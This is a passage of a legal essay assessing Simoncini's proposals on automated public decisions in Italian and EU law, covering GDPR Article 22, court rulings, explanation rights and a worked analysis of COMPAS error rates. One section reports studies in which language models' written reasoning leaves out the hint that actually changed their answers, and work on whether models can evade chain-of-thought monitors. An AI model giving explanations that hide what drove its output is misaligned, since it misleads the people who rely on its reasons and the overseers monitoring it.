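Later cases on proof have been more encouraging than Simoncini expected. In *SCHUFA*, a German credit agency calculated a person's score and a bank then refused her a loan. The agency argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court of Justice held that the score is also an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, because there would otherwise be a gap in the applicant's protection. The test therefore depends on how much weight the score carried, even if a human formally made the final decision. However, the case involved two separate companies, and the Court has not said that the same test applies to an official who uses his own ministry's software.

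Claimants can win, as drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber showed in 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human role in some decisions to block drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) also links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22. Exclusive reliance on automation is evidently difficult to prove, but less so when a court expects the organisation to show what its staff did.

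### Evidence on officials and algorithmic advice

Simoncini offers no data on whether people defer to algorithms in practice. Polish job centres provide a suggestive example. From 2014 they used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. That low rate is consistent with capture, though the clerks may also have thought the program was usually right.

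Experiments can separate these explanations better. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants making a hypothetical decision were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than advice from a human expert. This counts against the idea that algorithms have a special authority. It is weaker evidence about convenience, because advice from a colleague also saves effort and a short survey cannot reproduce months of working through a backlog.

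A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a larger effect of the kind Simoncini fears. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. The participants were equally likely to follow either AI's recommendations, so their oversight did not filter out the discrimination. However, they worked in personnel departments and banks, not in public offices.

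The strongest evidence on real public decisions comes from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Loomis's own state, where researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk score when deciding on bail. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), analysed 1,891 cases and found that the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of the decisions. An earlier analysis of the same trial had found that the score changed the decisions little overall. If the judge had deferred to the score, the decisions should have moved towards it much more clearly.

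The risk of capture therefore seems to depend on the setting, and Simoncini states it too generally. A bail judge with long experience and a short hearing may ignore a score. A clerk with hundreds of files, little time and a supervisor who expects agreement is probably less likely to ignore it, and Italian ministries probably employ more people like the clerk than like the judge.

### Simoncini's remedies

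Simoncini's first remedy is for courts to treat the principle as satisfied only if the official can give his own reasons for agreeing with the algorithm, or at least explain its logic. This is a better test than asking whether a human signed the decision, because it gives a court something to examine. It might not have helped Loomis, whose judge did give his own reasons. An official can also write plausible reasons after accepting the output, and the test has no safeguard against this.

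Simoncini's second, more ambitious remedy is "precautionary constitutionalism", which applies the precautionary principle from environmental law to technologies that may violate fundamental freedoms. Under that principle, established in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against serious damage. He argues that binding rules, above the level of ordinary statutes and of individual states, should apply before a technology spreads, since the harm may be hard to undo afterwards.

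In practice, this means building constitutional safeguards into the design of the software. Simoncini thinks lawyers must learn to express their principles in technical terms, and engineers should learn the reasons for those principles while they are students. He has less faith in outside ethics panels of the kind Google proposed, because they review a system after the company has invested in it.

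The AI Act has since adopted part of this approach. Under Article 14, the makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and must help those people stay aware that they may rely too much on the output. Simoncini's proposal is less specific, because it leaves open how serious or likely a harm must be before precaution applies. It also leaves open how to weigh that harm against the harm of keeping manual procedures, which can also be slow, arbitrary or careless.

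A modest precautionary design for the teachers' software could flag any transfer that sent a teacher far from home while a post in a preferred province was still free, and hold it until an official had recorded a reason. Officials would then review the cases most likely to be wrong without having to approve thousands of routine transfers.

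## Comprehensible reasons and non-discrimination

An official can check a program's output only if somebody can explain how the program arrived at it. Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR entitle people to know that an automated decision process exists and to receive meaningful information about its logic. The organisation must provide this unprompted under Articles 13 and 14, and on request under Article 15. In 2019 Simoncini called this entitlement knowability. He added that it has no effect without comprehensibility, because knowing that an algorithm exists is no use to someone who cannot understand its logic.

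### From the source code to the reasons

Suppose the ministry's software assigns a teacher from Bari to Milan, although posts in Bari are open. If she learns only that a program made the assignment, she knows that no official weighed her case and she can ask for more information, but she cannot yet tell whether anything went wrong.

The 2017 ruling on access would entitle her to the source code. A programmer could then discover, for instance, that the program reads her list of provinces in the wrong order. But to find out what happened to her, the programmer would also need the data on the vacant posts and the competing teachers.

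In judgment no. 881 of 2020, which Simoncini quotes, the Council of State required the authority to accompany the technical formula with explanations that translate it into the underlying legal rule. People must also be able to find out who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, what priorities it applies and which data they treated as relevant. Once the teacher has the rule in words, she can compare it with the statute, and her lawyer may be able to argue that the rule is unlawful even if the programmer implemented it correctly.

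The teacher still needs the reasons for her own posting. Article 3 of the 1990 law on administrative procedure requires the authority to state the facts and legal grounds that determined its decision. In her case, the ministry must state her score, which posts were still free when the program reached her name, and why another teacher got the post in Bari. She can then argue in court that the ministry recorded her score wrongly or that the other teacher had no right to priority.

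Giurdanella and Guarnaccia, the lawyers who distinguished acts in electronic form from acts produced by electronic processing, thought that a program could supply such reasons itself. In their view, automatically retrieving and linking rules and data already counts as giving "electronic" reasons. This is roughly right for the teachers' software, provided the ministry translates the result, because anyone with the rule and the data can retrace how the software assigned a post.

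### Systems that learn their own criteria

Simoncini objects that the idea of electronic reasons leaves out machine learning. A learning system derives its own criteria from past cases, often in a form its programmers cannot follow, and its output is a probability. Its makers design it to predict as accurately as possible whether something will happen, not to explain why. If the ministry trained a system on past postings to predict which teachers would stay in a post for three years, the system might give the Bari teacher a 31% chance, calculated from hundreds of variables. Even if the ministry published every weight in the model, she would have no rule to compare with the statute.

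He concludes that the duty to give meaningful information is structurally impossible to fulfil for such systems. He uses the canon-law term *rationabilitas* for the quality they lack. A system may be reasonable, in that its decisions suit their purpose, even if no one can reconstruct the steps that led to them. In the 2019 article, Simoncini also argued that if a rule binds people because it gives them a reason to act, it is hard to see why a decision without an intelligible reason should bind anyone.

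The objection is sound for large, complex models, but Simoncini is wrong to draw the line between deterministic and non-deterministic algorithms. A trained neural network can return the same output for the same input every time and still be opaque, while a short decision tree learned from data may fit on one page. He also lists fuzzy logic among the difficult cases, although engineers often write fuzzy systems as readable if-then rules. An authority can therefore sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a simpler model, perhaps with some loss of accuracy.

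His best-known illustration is weak too. In 2017, researchers at Facebook had two chatbots negotiate over a set of objects, and the chatbots drifted into a language that people could not understand. The 2020 chapter presents this as evidence that programmers may not understand a system's criteria. In *Il linguaggio dell'intelligenza artificiale e la tutela costituzionale dei diritti*, Simoncini (2023) gives a more ordinary explanation: the programmers had forgotten to require normal English, and they stopped the experiment because they wanted chatbots that could talk to people. The episode concerns how two programs communicated and shows little about how a program reaches a decision.

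### Who has to explain

Simoncini proposes to solve the problem by reading Article 22 of the GDPR together with Articles 13 to 15. On this reading, Article 22 requires a human to be involved so that they can supply the "meaningful information" required by the other three articles, and this information serves as the reasons for the decision. He hopes courts would then narrow the exceptions to Article 22. Even if someone had consented to an automated decision, a human would have to take part to keep the right to information effective.

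The proposal gives the human a definite job, but it does not fit the wording of the regulation well. Articles 13 to 15 require information about the logic "at least" where a decision falls under Article 22, which covers solely automated decisions. This implies that some decisions made without a human are lawful, and the articles place the duty to explain on the organisation. If an official took a real part in the decision, it would no longer be solely automated, and the person's claim to information under these articles would be less certain, though an Italian authority would still have to give reasons under the 1990 law. The proposal also does not help with an opaque model, because an official who cannot understand the model cannot explain it.

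French law instead addresses the problem by restricting the systems that an authority may use. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) concerned the law that adapted French data protection to the GDPR. According to Simoncini, the senators who had referred the law to the court argued that self-learning algorithms could revise the rules they apply, so the administration would not know the basis of its own decisions and could not publish its rules in advance.

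The judges struck down some wording on criminal-offence data but upheld most of the law, including its provision for wholly algorithmic administrative decisions, subject to conditions. The authority must fix the rules and criteria beforehand. It must also keep control of the processing and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the system handled the case. The judges also ruled that an individual decision cannot be based solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

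Simoncini rightly cites the ruling as support for intelligible reasons, but it also counts against his view that reasons require a human in each decision, because the French condition applies to the authority's control of the system as a whole. A model that an authority trains once and then freezes does not revise its rules in use, so the ban on self-revision would not apply to it. The authority would still breach its duty to explain if nobody could say how the model had treated the applicant.

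Simoncini expected the EU Court of Justice to settle what the GDPR's right to information guarantees in practice. In 2019 he had noted that a right to "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71 of the regulation's preamble, and that scholars doubted that it was enforceable. The Court ruled on the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment rated her insufficiently creditworthy. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that result.

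The Court held that Article 15 itself gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The organisation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computing step is enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the organisation claims a trade secret, it must submit the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

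The ruling weakens Simoncini's claim that nobody can fulfil this duty for a learning system. Even without understanding how its model works, the ministry in the earlier example could rerun it with altered data and tell the teacher that two more years of service would have kept her in Bari. But she still would not know why length of service should matter so much, or whether the statute allows it to. A public authority has to justify its criteria as well as describe their effect, so the GDPR explanation does not replace the reasons required by the 1990 law.

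### Translation and machine-written reasons

In the 2023 article, Simoncini separates two meanings of "comprehensible". Linguistic comprehensibility means that someone can translate the facts and criteria behind a decision into a language the affected person knows. Logical comprehensibility means that someone can reconstruct how those elements led to the result and how much each weighed. Only logical comprehensibility allows a court to judge whether the reasons are unreasonable, discriminatory or unlawful. He argues that the right of defence in Article 24 of the Constitution implies a right not to be subject to decisions by incomprehensible AI systems. He places this right above ordinary legislation, so a statute that ignored it would be unconstitutional. He also suggests extending it to very large private platforms, because Italian private law already requires reasons in some unequal relationships,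 such as when an employer dismisses a worker.

He supports the argument with a Constitutional Court ruling of 2000 on foreigners. To challenge an administrative act, a person must be able to know what it says, so he needs it in a language he understands. Where the authorities cannot translate an act into the person's own language, they use a widely spoken one such as English or French. Simoncini wants a similar "vehicular" language between machines and people. The analogy works for the teachers' software, whose code expresses a rule that a programmer can put into Italian. It works less well for a model that has learned its criteria from data, because there may be no rule in it to translate. In terms of his distinction between the two meanings, the logical problem may remain even if the linguistic one is solved.

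In the same article, Simoncini compares learning machines with children. Both learn from experience, he writes, but only children gradually become able to explain what they have learned. Language models now produce fluent explanations on request, so an office could easily let one draft both a decision and the reasons for it, but the written reasons may not match what drove the output.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the method shows how a plausible explanation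 can leave out the factor that changed the answer.

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more favourable result in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). When a task was so hard that the model had to work through it in writing, the text was much more informative about what the model was doing. A posting decision based on a few facts in a file may not be that hard, so a ministry can take little reassurance from this result.

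Officials' stated reasons may not match their real motives either, and courts mostly check whether the reasons are true and sufficient without examining the official's mind. But motives can still matter, because Italian courts can annul an act for misuse of power when the authority pursued an aim other than the one for which the law gave it the power, and false reasons hide that aim. The comparison used in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is a better check than the model's own account. If the reasons cite the teacher's score, the office can change the score, then other details in the file, and see which changes alter the posting.

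### The missing principle

Reasons that are true and clear may still rest on a discriminatory criterion. In 2019 Simoncini therefore added the "missing" principle of non-discrimination, which he found only in recital 71. Under this recital, organisations should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures for profiling, correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects based on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, union membership or health. A recital helps courts interpret a regulation but does not create a duty by itself. Simoncini extended recital 71 from profiling to every predictive algorithm.

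The principle is missing only in a narrow sense. Article 22 already restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health, but it does not cover programs that disadvantage a group without using such data. Outside data-protection law, the Italian Constitution, the EU Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights all prohibit discrimination. Simoncini relies on all three in the 2020 chapter and treats the recital as expressing a general principle that binds the authorities anyway.

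Simoncini traces algorithmic discrimination to the data. If the training data reflect an unjust society, the program will reproduce the injustice, which programmers sum up as "garbage in, garbage out". He compares this to the error David Hume found in moral philosophy, of deriving what ought to be from what is. He proposes correcting the input data.

### What the COMPAS figures show

Simoncini's evidence is a 2016 study of COMPAS, the risk-assessment program in the *Loomis* case. He attributes the study to a group of computer scientists, but the news organisation ProPublica conducted it. Jeff Larson and colleagues described the method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They collected scores for more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared them with the defendants' later criminal records. They calculated the main error rates from a smaller set of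 7,214 people whom they could follow for two years.

COMPAS's false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom it had rated medium or high risk, was 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Simoncini wrongly gives the second figure as 25% in both texts. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom it had rated low risk, was 28% for black defendants and 48% for white defendants, as he reports. Matias Barenstein (2019) later found that ProPublica had mishandled the two-year cut-off and so overstated how many people reoffended, but the mistake had little effect on these error rates.

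Simoncini infers from the gap that biased input data distorted the program. An example with two groups of 1,000 people shows that this does not follow. In both groups, 60% of those labelled high risk and 20% of those labelled low risk go on to reoffend, so each label is equally accurate in both. But 600 people in group A get the high-risk label, compared with 300 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
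|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffend | 360 | 180 |
| High risk, do not reoffend | 240 | 120 |
| Low risk, reoffend | 80 | 140 |
| Low risk, do not reoffend | 320 | 560 |
| False positive rate | 240 of 560 = 42.9% | 120 of 680 = 17.6% |
| False negative rate | 80 of 440 = 18.2% | 140 of 320 = 43.8% |

The error rates differ as sharply as those of COMPAS, and in the same direction, because 44% of group A reoffend and only 32% of group B do. Group A therefore has more people labelled high-risk, including more who do not reoffend. It also has fewer non-reoffenders in total, so a larger share of them is wrongly labelled.

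Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) expressed the general relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *PPV* the share of high-risk labels that prove correct, and *FPR* and *FNR* the false positive and false negative rates, then:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If *p* differs between two groups and PPV is the same, the groups cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR, unless the predictions are perfect.

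COMPAS comes close to this situation. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of black and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended, compared with 51% of all black and 39% of all white defendants. The company behind COMPAS defended the program by arguing that its scores meant much the same for both groups.

That does not prove the program is fair, because the study could count only recorded offences. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the records exaggerate the difference between the groups. The scores then look accurate because the researchers checked them against records with the same distortion. Simoncini may therefore be right about the data, but the error rates he cites cannot show it.

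His remedy is also incomplete. If the true rates of reoffending differ between two groups, error rates will still be unequal even when the data are perfectly accurate. Somebody must then decide whether a label should mean the same in both groups, or whether people who would not reoffend should run the same risk of a wrong label in both. That is a legal and political choice, which the people who train the system should not have to make alone.

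### Three principles or two

The 2020 chapter presents non-discrimination as its third pillar but ends with only two principles, non-exclusivity and comprehensibility. Simoncini explains that comprehensibility covers non-discrimination, because human intervention makes the reasons for a decision known, and the reasons show whether it discriminated. He accepts that a textbook can treat non-discrimination separately, but thinks that in practice nobody can apply any of the principles effectively without the others.

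This works when the discrimination appears in the reasons. If a program deducts points for belonging to a union, a translation of its rule will reveal it. But in the example of the two groups, a man in group A who is labelled high-risk and never reoffends might receive a true and clear explanation based on his age and earlier convictions, and a man in group B with the same record might receive the same explanation. Neither explanation would show that harmless people in group A are more than twice as likely to get the wrong label. Only someone with the results for both groups could see that.

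Complete knowledge of a rule does not show how it affects a population. This limit applies even if, as Simoncini could answer, comprehensibility covers the whole rule and the data behind it as well as the reasons in one case. He himself argued for the third principle on the ground that an algorithm can be knowable, comprehensible and subject to human control and still discriminate. If that is true, comprehensibility cannot fully replace non-discrimination.

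A case that Simoncini discussed in 2023 supports both sides. The delivery company Deliveroo ranked its riders by reliability and participation and let higher-ranked riders book shifts first. Riders who missed a booked shift, or cancelled it less than 24 hours ahead, lost points whatever the reason. Trade unions sued, and in December 2020 the Bologna labour court found indirect discrimination because the system treated riders who were on strike or ill the same as those who had stayed away for trivial reasons.

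In this case the judges could recognise the discrimination from the criteria, as the merger of the two principles would suggest. But they did so without fully understanding the algorithm, because the company had not shown exactly how it worked. They faulted a rule that ignored why riders had missed shifts. Their reasoning did not depend on biased training data, and the records of missed shifts could be entirely accurate.

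Other lawyers and the legislature have kept three principles. Carloni treats non-discrimination under a separate heading. Laviola (2020), in *Algoritmico, troppo algoritmico*, lists it as the third principle in judgment no. 8472 and says it requires suitable technical and organisational measures when an organisation processes data. The organisation must take these measures for the system as a whole, before any individual asks for reasons. Article 30 of the 2023 public contracts code lists algorithmic non-discrimination separately from comprehensibility and requires measures to prevent discriminatory effects on bidders.

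Italian procedural law also has a separate rule of evidence for discrimination cases. Under Article 28 of Legislative Decree 150 of 2011, a claimant can use statistics to establish a presumption of discrimination, which the defendant must then disprove. For the teachers' software, the ministry could compare how often women and men received the province they ranked first, and check whether differences in score or in the posts available explained any gap.
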